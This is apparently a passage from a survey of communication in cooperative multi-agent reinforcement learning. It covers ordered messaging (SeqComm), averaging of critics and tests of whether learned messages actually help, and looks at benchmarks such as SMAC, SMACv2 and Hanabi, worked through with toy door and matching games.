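Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, let agents choose one after another and announce actual actions instead of predictions. Their method, SeqComm, has two phases at every step:

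1. In the negotiation phase, the agents exchange encoded observations. Each uses a learned model of the environment to estimate the team's return if it chose first, averaged over several possible orders for the rest. The agent with the highest estimate goes first, and the others repeat the procedure for the remaining places.
2. In the launching phase, the agents choose in this order, and each sends its choice to those that have not yet chosen. They then all act at the same moment.

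In the climbing game, suppose agent 1 announces its action before agent 2 chooses. Agent 2 then has a stationary problem, since the reward for each pair of actions is fixed, and it learns to answer a with a, b with b and c with c. Agent 1's values still change while agent 2 learns. They start at its average rewards against a random partner, where c is highest, and end at 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. The team finds the optimum if agent 1 keeps trying all three actions until its values reach these levels, but earns 5 if agent 1 settles on c too early.

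Ding and colleagues prove that a team whose agents choose actions in order improves steadily and converges if the agents update their policies one at a time and limit the size of each change. The proof holds for any order, but it does not guarantee the best joint policy. In their one-step game with several local optima, the team found the best one when agent A chose first, but often got stuck at a worse one when B chose first or when both chose at the same time.

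Ding and colleagues tested SeqComm on three tasks where agents could not see each other, and it got higher rewards than every method they compared it with. Intention Sharing did worst among the methods with messages, which they attribute to its circular predictions, but it still beat agents without messages. SeqComm also won more battles on four StarCraft maps where they cut the agents' sight range from 9 to 2 and hid their allies. Intention Sharing won none, but this is weak evidence about sharing plans because the version they tested was built on MADDPG, which does poorly in StarCraft. SeqComm did worse with a fixed or random order than with its negotiated order, though usually still better than TarMAC, whose agents share only encoded observations.

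The method takes time because n agents need about n − 1 further rounds of messages at every step. Ding and colleagues consider it most suitable for tasks that tolerate delay, such as managing inventories.

### Averaging what the agents have learned

Agents on a network can also share the parameters of their value estimates. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) considers agents that each observe only their own reward but aim to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent trains its own policy and critic, then averages its critic's parameters with those of its neighbours. *Decentralized Deterministic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this averaging leads the agents to agree on one estimate of the team's value function.

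Suppose a joint action gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If the agents learn separately, A's estimate approaches 1 and B's approaches 0. If they replace both estimates with their average after every update, both approach ½, the team's true average, although neither agent learns the other's reward.

The 2018 paper proves convergence for value functions that are linear in their parameters. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Mannor and colleagues, 2019) extends such guarantees to nonlinear functions with a different algorithm, whose error bound after T iterations is proportional to 1/T. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adds the averaging step to MADDPG, so its agents no longer need centralised training.

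Averaging lets the agents agree on the value of their current joint policy, but that value still changes whenever one of them changes its policy. The theory also assumes that every agent sees the whole state. When Chu and colleagues let agents see only their neighbourhood, averaging critics led to a higher cost than sending no messages in three of the four tasks (528.9 compared with 369.7 in Monaco, for example), and a lower cost only for the platoon that was slowing down. One plausible reason is that junctions with different surroundings need different value estimates.

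### Messages that change their meaning

In most systems that learn to communicate, the sender learns a code instead of using announcements with a fixed meaning, so its messages come from a policy that changes during training like any other.

Suppose that in the door game A sends "1" for left and "0" for right, B follows the code, and the team earns 1. If A swaps the two signals, B opens the wrong door every time and the team earns 0. If B ignored the messages, it would find the parcel half the time, so listening makes B more vulnerable to changes in A's policy.

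B may also be slow to recover. Before the swap, its table entries for the message "1" were 1 for the left door and 0 for the right. After the swap, the left door earns nothing, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its entry falls by a tenth each time B tries it. The entry always stays above 0, so B never switches unless it sometimes explores. If B has tried the right door once since the swap, that door's entry is 0.1, and B needs about 22 failures with the left door before it prefers the right one. Meanwhile, A has learned that its new code earns nothing and may have swapped back.

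Agreeing on a code is itself a matching game. A chooses between two codes, B chooses between two ways of reading them, and the team earns 1 if the choices match. The channel solves the partial observability of the door game, but the robots must now learn a shared code, and while they do, each faces a changing partner. Amoh and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a feedback loop, since messages change how the other agents act.

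In a team, however, a settled code is stable, because a robot that abandons it alone reduces the shared reward from 1 to 0. The objection is strongest early in training, before the agents have a code, and when later changes to a network alter its messages as a side effect.

### Keeping the code stable

Shared gradients, as in DIAL, coordinate the changes on both sides. In the earlier example, B valued the left door at ½ + 0.1m and the right door at ½ − 0.1m when A sent the number m. Now replace 0.1 with a weight w that B also learns, and let A send m for left and −m for right. If A always opens the parcel's door, the correct door is worth 1 to B, and B's estimate of it is ½ + wm. A small gradient step on the squared error changes m in proportion to (½ − wm)w and w in proportion to (½ − wm)m. The product wm therefore changes in proportion to

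(½ − wm)(w² + m²)

This is positive whenever wm is below ½, so small steps always move the two halves of the code towards agreement. If the robots start with opposite codes, wm is negative, and the half with the smaller value changes sign. Large or noisy steps can still disturb the code. The method also works only while training connects the agents' networks.

Slower changes also help, because they give the receiver time to adapt. MADDPG calculates its learning targets from delayed copies of all the agents' networks. Each update moves a copy 1 per cent of the way towards the current network, so it closes about 63 per cent of a gap in 100 updates. This steadies the targets, but the agents still act on their current policies, so a sudden change in the sender's code would immediately mislead the receiver.

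Stored messages can also be out of date. In *MA-Dreamer* (2022), agents learn a model of the environment and train in imagined episodes, which they generate anew from the latest model. They exchange messages within these episodes, so they never train on messages from an old communication protocol.

A code can also be tied to something outside the agents' learning. Wittner describes doing this during training through supervised alignment with natural language. The simplest version is a fixed protocol, in which the designer decides that "left" means the parcel is on the left. B's belief after hearing "left" is then always correct, and only A's choice of door can still change, as in the second row of the first table.

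Even with a fixed protocol, agents may have to decide when to send a message. Wang, Everett and How trained two agents to reach a goal at the same time. Every message contained the sender's position, so its meaning could not drift, but the agents had to learn when to send one. When both could always see each other's position, MADDPG did about as well as versions with memory. When they depended on messages, R-MADDPG, the version with memory, did better with a tenth of the messages than MADDPG did with enough for every step. The meaning of silence can also change. If A reports only when the parcel is on the right, B can infer from silence that it is on the left only as long as A keeps to that rule.

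## Experiments on whether communication helps

Learning agents may fall short of the best policies that the theorems describe, as the fully informed team did in Liu and colleagues' grid task. Experiments therefore have to measure how much agents gain from a channel they must learn to use, and check that the messages cause the gain.

### Hunters that share what they know

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) tests whether agents that communicate do better than the same number of independent learners. Hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter is a Q-learner that perceives only the relative position of the nearest prey, and only when that prey is within its sight range. It gets a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. Tan counted the steps needed for a capture during training and in tests after the hunters'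 policies had settled.

The hunters' messages had fixed meanings, such as coordinates, so the hunters did not have to learn a code. The experiments therefore measure the value of the information separately from the difficulty of agreeing on a code.

In the simplest case, one hunter works with a scout that moves at random and cannot catch prey. At every step, the scout reports its move and what it sees. The hunter knows where the scout started, so it can convert the report into its own coordinates. If the scout is three squares to the east and sees prey two squares to its own west, the prey is one square east of the hunter. The hunter uses the report only when it can't see any prey itself. With a scout, the hunter needed fewer steps to catch prey, and the benefit grew with the scout's sight range. With the shortest sight range, the difference during training was not statistically significant.

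Tan then let two hunters scout for each other and compared them with two independent hunters at three sight ranges.

| Sight range | Steps to a capture in training | Steps to a capture in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | More with sharing | No significant difference |
| Middle | No significant difference | Fewer with sharing |
| Longest | Fewer with sharing | Fewer with sharing |

At the shortest range, a hunter could not keep the prey in sight long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The reports slowed learning even though they were correct and immediate and carried no penalty.

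In another set of experiments, the two hunters shared what they had learned instead of what they saw. Tan tried three ways of doing this:

- Both hunters use and update a single table.
- The hunters keep separate tables and average them every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- After a capture, the successful hunter sends its partner the whole episode, and the partner replays it to update its own table.

All three sped up learning, and none was clearly better than the others. But independent hunters eventually performed just as well, since each could catch prey alone. Episodes from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey helped even more early in training.

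Averaging tables can take more communication than reporting episodes. With a sight range of four squares, for example, a hunter can perceive prey in 9 × 9 = 81 relative positions, or see none, so its table has 82 rows. With four possible moves, that makes 328 entries. If the hunters average their tables every 10 steps, each sends about 33 entries per step. A hunter reporting an episode sends only one observation, action and reward per step.

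#### Tasks that need two hunters

Sharing changed the hunters' final performance when a capture required both of them to be on or next to the prey. With two prey on the grid, the hunters had to choose the same one, as in the matching game. Independent hunters could not tell whether their partner was nearby. Each approached the nearest prey, they failed whenever they chose different ones, and their performance never stabilized at a good level.

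Tan compared independent hunters with hunters that could see a partner within sight range, and with hunters that also sent each other their observations and locations. Both of these kinds learned more slowly than the independent hunters at first. Seeing the partner adds a second relative position to a hunter's observation, so at a sight range of four the table grows from 82 rows to as many as 82² = 6,724. But hunters that could see their partner eventually overtook the independent ones, and in the two-prey task those that also sent messages did best.

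The comparison with hunters that only see each other separates the effect of messages from the effect of sensing a partner. Part of the gain over independent hunters required no messages. However, the training curves for these joint tasks come from typical single runs, so they show the order of the three methods more reliably than the size of the differences.

### Testing whether messages matter

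When agents use neural networks, adding a communication channel changes the information they have, but it also adds inputs and parameters to the receiver's network. In systems such as DIAL, the receiver's error also helps to train the sender. Any of these changes could raise the reward, so researchers need several tests to isolate the effect of the messages.

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
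|---|---|---|
| Train another team from scratch without a channel | The total gain from having the channel | The other team's network may be smaller |
| Train an equally large network with blank or random messages | The gain from what the messages contain | Random messages may disturb learning |
| Silence the channel after training | How much the trained team depends on the channel | The network may never have received a blank message |
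| Shuffle messages between rounds after training | How much the trained team depends on their content | The team might have learned to do without them |

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* against relying on tests that silence messages after training, because neural networks can fail when their inputs differ from those they trained on. Suppose both robots in the matching game have learned to open the left door, and A always sends the number m = 1. B's network happens to open left whenever 2m − 1 is positive. If an experimenter sets m to 0, B opens the right door and the reward falls from 1 to 0, although the message never carried any information. Shuffling the messages between rounds leaves m at 1 and the reward unchanged, which is the correct result.

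Shuffling messages between rounds is just as informative in the door game. If A reports the parcel's side and B follows the report, a report from another round is right half the time, so shuffling lowers the average reward from 1 to ½.

But a team can depend on messages it doesn't need. Suppose that in the matching game A picks a door at random each round and announces it, and B opens the same one. Shuffling the messages then lowers the average reward from 1 to ½. A team trained without a channel would still earn 1, because both robots could learn to always open the left door. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training each method from scratch with and without communication. Eccles and colleagues did this for Treasure Hunt.

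### Agents that only seem to communicate

Researchers often test for positive signalling by checking whether an agent's messages match what it sees or does. Lowe and colleagues showed that messages can pass this check without affecting other agents.

They trained pairs of agents on one-step games in which each agent had its own reward table. Both agents saw both tables, took turns sending messages, and then acted at the same time. Each agent had two, four or eight actions, and the channel had slightly more symbols than that.

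When the reward tables stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games where their interests partly agreed, each agent settled on a single action, much as robots in the matching game can settle on a door. Lowe and colleagues then drew new reward tables every round, which made the other agent's choice harder to predict. With this change, the agents' messages seemed to indicate their actions.

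Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. With two actions, it is at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Agents that sent random symbols scored between 0.001 and 0.016.

| Version | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random symbols instead of the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
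| The message output is never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Replacing every message with a random symbol throughout training left the senders about as consistent as before, so influence on their partners cannot explain why they learned this behaviour. The rewards hardly changed either. With four actions, for example, agents earned 1.63 on average with real messages and 1.60 with random ones.

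This happened because the outputs for actions and messages shared hidden layers, which learned to separate situations that called for different actions. A message output computed from these layers will tend to produce different symbols in those situations, even if its weights are random. When actions and messages had separate networks, most of the effect disappeared.

The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because the reward tables already contained most of the useful information. When Lowe and colleagues trained a further network to predict an agent's action, it did about as well without the agent's message as with it. Neither agent knew a fact about the world that the other lacked, so a message could convey only an intention, which was easy to guess. This limits how far the result extends, because in the door game B can get the information in A's message from no other source.

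#### Measuring whether anyone listens

To measure positive listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. They hold the situation fixed, change the message, and observe how the receiver's action probabilities change:

influence = Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) ÷ p(a) ]

The sum runs over all messages m and all of the receiver's actions a. The term p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver chooses a after message m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the messages the sender might send. In the randomised games, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's behaviour in 89.3 per cent of test rounds with two actions and 99.9 per cent with eight.

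Holding the situation fixed matters because averaging over situations can hide the effect of messages on actions. Suppose the robots earn 1 for opening the same door in half of all rounds, and 1 for opening different doors in the other half. Both robots know which kind of round it is, and A truthfully announces a door it has picked at random. B opens the announced door in the first kind of round and the other door in the second. Over all rounds, B opens left half the time whichever door A announces, so its actions look unrelated to the messages. Within each kind of round, the influence is 1 bit, the largest possible value.

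The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore even informative signals. A receiver may also respond to signals that carry no information. If A sends random symbols in the door game and B opens left after "1" and right after "0", B's choice depends entirely on the message, but the team still earns only ½. Measures of signalling and listening can explain why a channel helps or fails to help, but researchers still need to check the reward to know whether it helps.

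### Do the benchmarks need shared information?

Communication can help only if some agents know something that others don't. Comparing teams given different amounts of information shows whether a task meets this condition. The table gives the best expected reward in four small games when the robots cannot communicate.

| Game | No observations | Own observations only | Everyone's observations |
|---|---|---|---|
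| Door game | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Door game in which each robot has its own sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time | ½ | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Door game with the parcel always on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the last two columns is the most that sharing observations can add to the best policy. In the last two games that difference is 0, so an experiment there could only show whether messages make learning faster or slower.

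#### StarCraft battles that agents can win without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the set of 14 battles on which many of the methods described so far were tested. Each map always has the same units and starting positions. If the transitions were also deterministic, an optimal joint policy could ignore all observations, because each agent could replay a fixed sequence of actions.

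To find out how close SMAC comes to this, Ellis and colleagues trained agents that observed only the current time step and their own ID number. The learning algorithms could still use the full state during training. On four maps, these agents trained with MAPPO did as well as agents with normal observations. On others, including 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. They failed entirely on only four maps: five marines against six, six units against eight, a mixed team of eight against nine, and six units defending a corridor against 24.

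Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX network's team values at each step from the time step alone. The typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of an episode, and it peaked at about 15 per cent.

SMAC is partially observable because no unit sees the whole battlefield. But units can see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so a unit can usually walk up to an enemy it sees and attack without information from its teammates. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that matters for another agent's present or future choices and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer. The door game meets this condition, but the matching game does not.

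The SMACv2 benchmark randomizes the units and starting positions in every battle and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Agents that saw only the time step did not learn a good policy on any map. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, so access to the full state in training gave little benefit.

Random starts make observations necessary, but they don't guarantee that agents need each other's observations. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which the first unit to spot an enemy can always see it within range, while each of its allies can see that enemy only with probability p. At p = 1 allies' sight has no added restriction, and at p = 0 only the first unit sees the enemy. Six units fight five, with no message channel. At p = 1, teams came close to solving some of the maps, but at p = 0 they struggled to reach modest win rates, and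 they did about as badly at p = 0.5.

The difference between p = 1 and p = 0 suggests how much agents could gain by reporting enemies to each other. It appeared only after Ellis and colleagues changed the task in two ways. They removed the information agents normally receive about which attacks are available, because this information alone nearly eliminated the difference. They also gave the team an additional unit, because in five-against-five battles the agents seemed to struggle too much with basic skills for hidden enemies to matter much.

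#### Blind agents and conventions

Tessera and colleagues designed a prediction game for four agents. At each step, an agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The team's reward depends only on the accuracy of the predictions. The agents learned with independent PPO, using networks with or without memory. Blind versions received no observations, not even the time step.

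| Test | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two of them replaced by agents with fixed behaviour | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents succeeded because they could choose actions that were easy to predict. If every agent always chooses the same action, no agent needs to see the others. The sighted agents mostly did this too, since their actions depended only weakly on their observations. Messages could hardly have improved on 9.97, so even an excellent communication protocol would have shown almost no gain in this game.

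The replacement agents cycled through the actions, repeating each for a few steps and starting from a random point in the cycle. When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside such partners from the beginning, networks with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycle. Networks without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same algorithm therefore learned to use observations when the task required them.

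Tessera and colleagues then examined three established benchmarks:

- In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their partners' cards but not their own and have to exchange clues. The agents' actions depended strongly on their observations, with mutual information at 69 per cent of its maximum. But networks without memory scored almost as well as those with it. Tessera and colleagues note that their agents could see the whole discard pile, which may have reduced the need to remember.
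- In MaBrax, several agents control different parts of one simulated robot, and each sees its own joints and those of its neighbours. Networks without memory did better than those with it, and blind agents still earned substantial rewards in some of the tasks.
- In SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles with SMACv2's random starts, memory helped a great deal. The mutual information between observations and actions was only 22 per cent of its maximum, however.

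Of these three, Hanabi is the clearest test of communication, because each player can see its partner's cards but not its own. The robot tasks are the weakest test. A low reward for blind agents would not prove that agents need to share anything, since their own observations might be enough. Tessera and colleagues used only independent PPO with separate networks, so agents that share a network or train with a centralised critic may behave differently.

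### Recent comparisons with teams that send no messages

Amoh and colleagues designed a task that clearly splits information among the agents. Three specialist doctors, such as a cardiologist, a pulmonologist and a neurologist, manage 100 patients. Each doctor sees only the risk factors in their own specialty and chooses low-, medium- or high-intensity treatment. The team loses reward for misdiagnoses, harmful drug combinations and excessive use of resources.

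Amoh and colleagues' method, SeqComm-DFL, combines messages scored by their value to the receiver with a learned order of speaking. It reached rewards between −70 and −30, while Optimal Model Design (OMD), the method they extended, levelled off at about −200. Patients improved by an average of 0.2 per step with SeqComm-DFL and 0.05 with OMD. Amoh and colleagues describe the rewards as four to six times higher, but a ratio of negative rewards depends on where zero is set, so the improvement in patients' health is easier to interpret.

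The comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages, because SeqComm-DFL also adds value decomposition and new training losses to OMD. When Amoh and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell by 12 per cent without the loss that scores messages by their value, 9.1 per cent without the speaking order, and 5.4 per cent without the rule for choosing who leads. All three versions still had a communication channel, so retraining the whole system with blank messages would show more directly what communication adds.

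Amoh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the best policy gains from communication:

gain ≥ Δ ÷ (1 − γ) × Σᵢ max(0, Iᵢ − log 2) ÷ log |Aᵢ|

Δ is the smallest loss from a wrong action, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions agent i has, and Iᵢ is the information about agent i's best action that the state contains but the agent's own observation does not. In a one-step game with four doors, γ can be 0 and Δ is 1. Iᵢ is 0 for robot A and log 4 for robot B, so the bound is (log 4 − log 2) ÷ log 4 = ½. Messages actually raise the reward from ¼ to 1, a gain of ¾. With two doors, Iᵢ for B is log 2 and the bound is 0, although messages still add ½. A positive bound therefore proves that a task needs communication, but a task can also need it when the bound is 0.

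On four of the original SMAC maps, SeqComm-DFL won between 59 and 78 per cent of battles after limited training, 13 to 15 points more than SeqComm, the earlier method with ordered messages, and 26 to 30 points more than OMD. Amoh and colleagues did not compare it with QMIX or MAPPO, though both reach near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps with enough training. They also tested the method's components on a map where three units fight five, which is not among the four on which Ellis and colleagues' agents failed without observations. On such a map, agents may win more after limited training because they learned faster, not because they needed each other's information.

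*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) compares agents with and without messages when a team learns several tasks at once. In its method, MCS, each agent encodes its observation as a fixed-length vector, however many units it can see, and an attention threshold removes unimportant messages. Another training objective makes the messages informative about the agents' policies, so they can help receivers predict actions as well as see more of the state.

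MCS did better than multi-task methods without messages on SMAC, simulated football and a benchmark called AliceBob. It also beat single-task methods, both with and without messages. The multi-task baselines help check whether the gain comes only from learning several tasks together. But MCS also has its own network design and training objective, which could explain part of the gain, and Ellis and colleagues have questioned how much the original SMAC maps depend on hidden information.

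Those doubts apply less to Shaik and colleagues' gain over MAPPO in the battle of six units against eight, one of the four maps that agents could not win without observations. However, agents' need for observations on this map does not show that they need to share them.

Pooling information during training does not reliably help either. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared centralised with independent Q-learning in a predator-prey grid game, varying the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse. The agents used tables rather than neural networks, so problems specific to neural networks cannot explain the result. A possible reason is that centralised learning needs a larger table, which also slowed Tan's hunters early in training.

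## Replacing messages with memory, inference and observed behaviour

Messages add little in many benchmarks partly because agents can get the information they need in other ways. An agent may remember what it saw earlier, infer what is out of sight, learn a teammate's habits, or watch what the teammate does.

All of these methods depend on the agent's own history, which limits what they can achieve. In the door game, robot B's history is blank wherever the parcel is, so B cannot work out the parcel's location from it. B can do better only if its history depends on where the parcel is. Since B cannot sense the parcel itself, only A can create that dependence, by sending a message or by doing something that B can see.

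### Memory

A recurrent network keeps a vector h, which it updates at every step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the update is

h ← (1 − z) h + z h̃

The network computes h̃, a candidate for the new memory, from the latest observation and the old memory h. Each entry of h has a gate value z between 0 and 1. An entry keeps its old value when z is near 0 and takes its value from h̃ when z is near 1. The network learns from the team's rewards what to remember, so an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still build a rough substitute for a belief state.

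Suppose that in the door game the parcel stays behind the same door for ten rounds, and B sees after each round whether the team found it. A always opens the parcel's door. B starts with the left door, keeps it after a success and switches after a failure. The team earns ½ on average in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.5. It would average 5 if B always opened left. Memory works here because the outcome of the first round depends on where the parcel is. If the parcel is instead placed at random before every round, the average falls back to 5.

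In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' traffic junction, cars without messages also failed less than half as often when they had an LSTM. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses the agents' memories in training as well. Its value estimate takes a learned summary of all the agents' recurrent networks as input instead of the true state, because the agents act on what they remember.

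*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) introduces HearSee, a task that memory cannot solve. Two agents must reach a landmark. One knows the landmark's position but not its own, and the other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's. Recurrent agents that trained with QMIX and used only their own observations scored −62.2 on average (higher is better), while agents that could receive each other's observations at least some of the time scored −28.8.

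### Inferring what teammates see

An agent can also learn to guess its teammates' observations. *MA2E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a masked auto-encoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. During training, the algorithm has every agent's recent observations and actions, and it hides those of some randomly chosen agents for the network to reconstruct from the rest. During play, each agent gives the network only its own recent history and uses the reconstruction of its teammates' histories to choose an action. The network is first trained on data from random play, because poor guesses would otherwise disrupt the policy's learning.

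The agent computes the reconstruction from its own history, so the reconstruction adds no information. A large enough recurrent network could in principle learn the same policy without it. The benefit comes from the training signal, which compares each guess with what the teammate actually saw, whereas the team's reward may depend on many other things.

Kang and colleagues added their method to QMIX and compared it with three systems whose agents exchange messages during play. The table gives the percentage of StarCraft battles won after two million training steps.

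| Map | MA2E, no messages | MAIC | QMIX with attention | CommFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units against five | 99 | 86 | 41 | 6 |
| Five marines against six | 48 | 69 | 81 | 61 |
| Six units against 24 in a corridor | 91 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Six units against eight | 53 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Mixed team of ten against twelve | 79 | 97 | 20 | 0 |

These results largely reflect how fast each method learns. MAIC won no battles of six units against eight here, but *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that it won 54.6 per cent after 7.5 million steps, though with different time limits. On the map with three units against five, plain QMIX converged after 3.52 million steps and QMIX with MA2E after 2.03 million.

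Ellis and colleagues' results with agents that saw only the time step suggest that the fixed starting positions in these battles also make teammates easier to guess. Kang and colleagues therefore randomised the starting positions on the three-against-five map, and their method still did much better than QMIX alone. Its advantage was smaller in SMACv2, where unit types also vary.

MA2E did no better than plain QMIX on a map that resembles the door game, and agents with messages won more often. The enemies start in a randomly chosen corner, and the team's scout starts beside them. The two attackers start out of the scout's sight and need to know which corner to attack. In the door game itself, if 0 stands for "left" and 1 for "right", the reconstruction of A's observation that minimises B's average squared error is ½, a value A never observes.

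*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) presents *SMPE²*, in which each agent reconstructs only the informative features of its teammates' observations. The method assumes collective observability, meaning that the joint observations are enough to tell states apart. This condition does not guarantee that any single agent can make the inference, since the door game also meets it. *M2I2* (2025) combines inference with communication by having each agent reconstruct the whole state from the messages it receives.

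Reconstruction can also create a mismatch between training and execution. *Reconstruction-Guided Policy* (Liang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods in which agents act on features of the true state during training but on a reconstruction of those features during execution. These agents therefore first encounter reconstruction errors during execution.

### Filling in lost messages

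Inference is also useful when a channel works only some of the time. In MARO, the method of Santos and colleagues, the agents learn to act on everyone's observations while an LSTM learns to predict how those observations change from one step to the next. During play, each agent uses the observations that arrive and the LSTM's predictions for the rest, then feeds those predictions back into the LSTM to predict the next step.

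A simpler approach is to reuse the last message. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which receivers store each teammate's latest message until it is too old, and senders transmit again only when the content has changed enough or too much time has passed. Suppose a teammate last reported that it was on square 3 and moving east by one square per step. Two steps later, a receiver reusing that message still places the teammate on square 3, when a good prediction would be square 5.

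Santos and colleagues tested MARO with channels that worked with a random probability between 0 and 1. They compared it with agents that never shared observations and agents that replaced missing observations with zeros, some of which had trained with observations randomly missing. All the agents had memory. The table gives the average returns with QMIX (higher is better).

| Task | Never share | Zeros | Zeros, practised with losses | MARO |
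|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −28.8 |
| Four agents, each sees one coordinate of the positions | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,024.6 | −850.0 |
| Three agents, each sees only itself and the landmarks | −416.1 | −407.3 | −401.4 | −382.3 |
| Foraging for food together | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Santos and colleagues report that MARO equalled or beat every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm. It did worse in foraging, especially when few messages arrived, probably because its agents never had to rely on predictions during training. When the researchers dropped observations in training and filled the gaps with predictions, its foraging score rose from 0.44 to 0.60.

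In all these tests, every message arrived at the first step. In HearSee, one early report of a landmark that stays in place is enough if the receiver can keep track of its own movements. MARO therefore makes a message useful for longer, but these tests don't show that agents can do without the first message.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of robots. During training, its predictor can learn from the true message even when the simulated channel loses it.

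### Modelling other agents

An agent that can predict its partner's likely actions has less need for messages. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a method by Raileanu and others in which an agent's network takes the state, its own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal as inputs. To predict the other agent's action, the agent swaps the two goals and runs the same network. It then compares the prediction with what the other agent did and adjusts its guess. This works best when agents with the same goal would act alike. A method by He and others instead trains a separate network to represent the other agent's behaviour, which can also track changes in that behaviour.

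Suppose that in the matching game B thinks it equally likely that A always opens left, always opens right, or tosses a coin. After seeing A open left three times, B rules out "always right" and gives "always left" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + ⅛) = 8/9. It expects A to open left again with probability 8/9 + ½ × 1/9, or about 0.94, and can match A without a message.

An agent can have a perfect model of its partner's policy without knowing what the partner currently sees. In the door game, B may know that A always opens the parcel's door and still not know which door that is. Likewise, the listener in Lowe and colleagues' task needed the speaker's symbol even when the agents had learned to estimate each other's policies.

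Modelling also becomes harder when both agents learn. Papoudakis and colleagues describe LOLA, a method in which an agent chooses its update assuming that the other agent is also about to take a learning step. Suppose A opens left in the matching game with probability p = 0.6 and B with probability q = 0.4. The expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so its slope is 2q − 1 = −0.2 for A and 2p − 1 = 0.2 for B. Ordinary learners therefore both move their probabilities towards ½, where they match only half the time.

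If A anticipates that B will move up by its full slope of 0.2, A expects q to become 0.6 and sees that raising p would raise q further. A's slope becomes 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so A moves towards left and B follows. But if B anticipates A's step in the same way, B's slope becomes −0.6. A then moves further towards left and B further towards right, each expecting the other to give way. LOLA has produced cooperation in other games, but here it helps only if one robot anticipates and the other adapts without anticipating.

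### Signalling through ordinary actions

If B could watch A open a door before choosing its own, B could open the same door, and the team would earn 1 without a separate channel. Wittner calls this implicit communication and compares it to the pheromone trails that ants leave for each other.

Agents can sometimes coordinate through their shared environment without deliberately signalling to each other. Sekaran and Sen (1994), in *Learning with friends and foes*, had two Q-learners push a block along a straight path to a goal. Each agent chose the strength and angle of its push, and neither needed to know that the other existed. After every push, each received a reward of 50 × 1.15^(−d), where d is the block's sideways distance from the path. The reward was therefore 50 on the path and about 25 at a distance of five units. By about 400 trials, the agents consistently reached the goal in all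 100 runs, pushing at different angles that together kept the block on course. They also learned faster than a single active agent. Both agents could perceive the block's distance from the path, so neither had information that the other needed.

The card game Hanabi is harder because players cannot see their own cards. A player can spend one of a limited supply of shared tokens on a hint, which names a colour or rank and points to all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Hints must be true. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) notes that a single hint usually cannot identify a card completely. For example, a hint that a card is red leaves five possible ranks.

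Players get around this limit with conventions. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of hinting at playable cards where possible. If red 3 is the next red card the team needs, a player who follows this convention can infer from "this card is red" that it is probably the 3.

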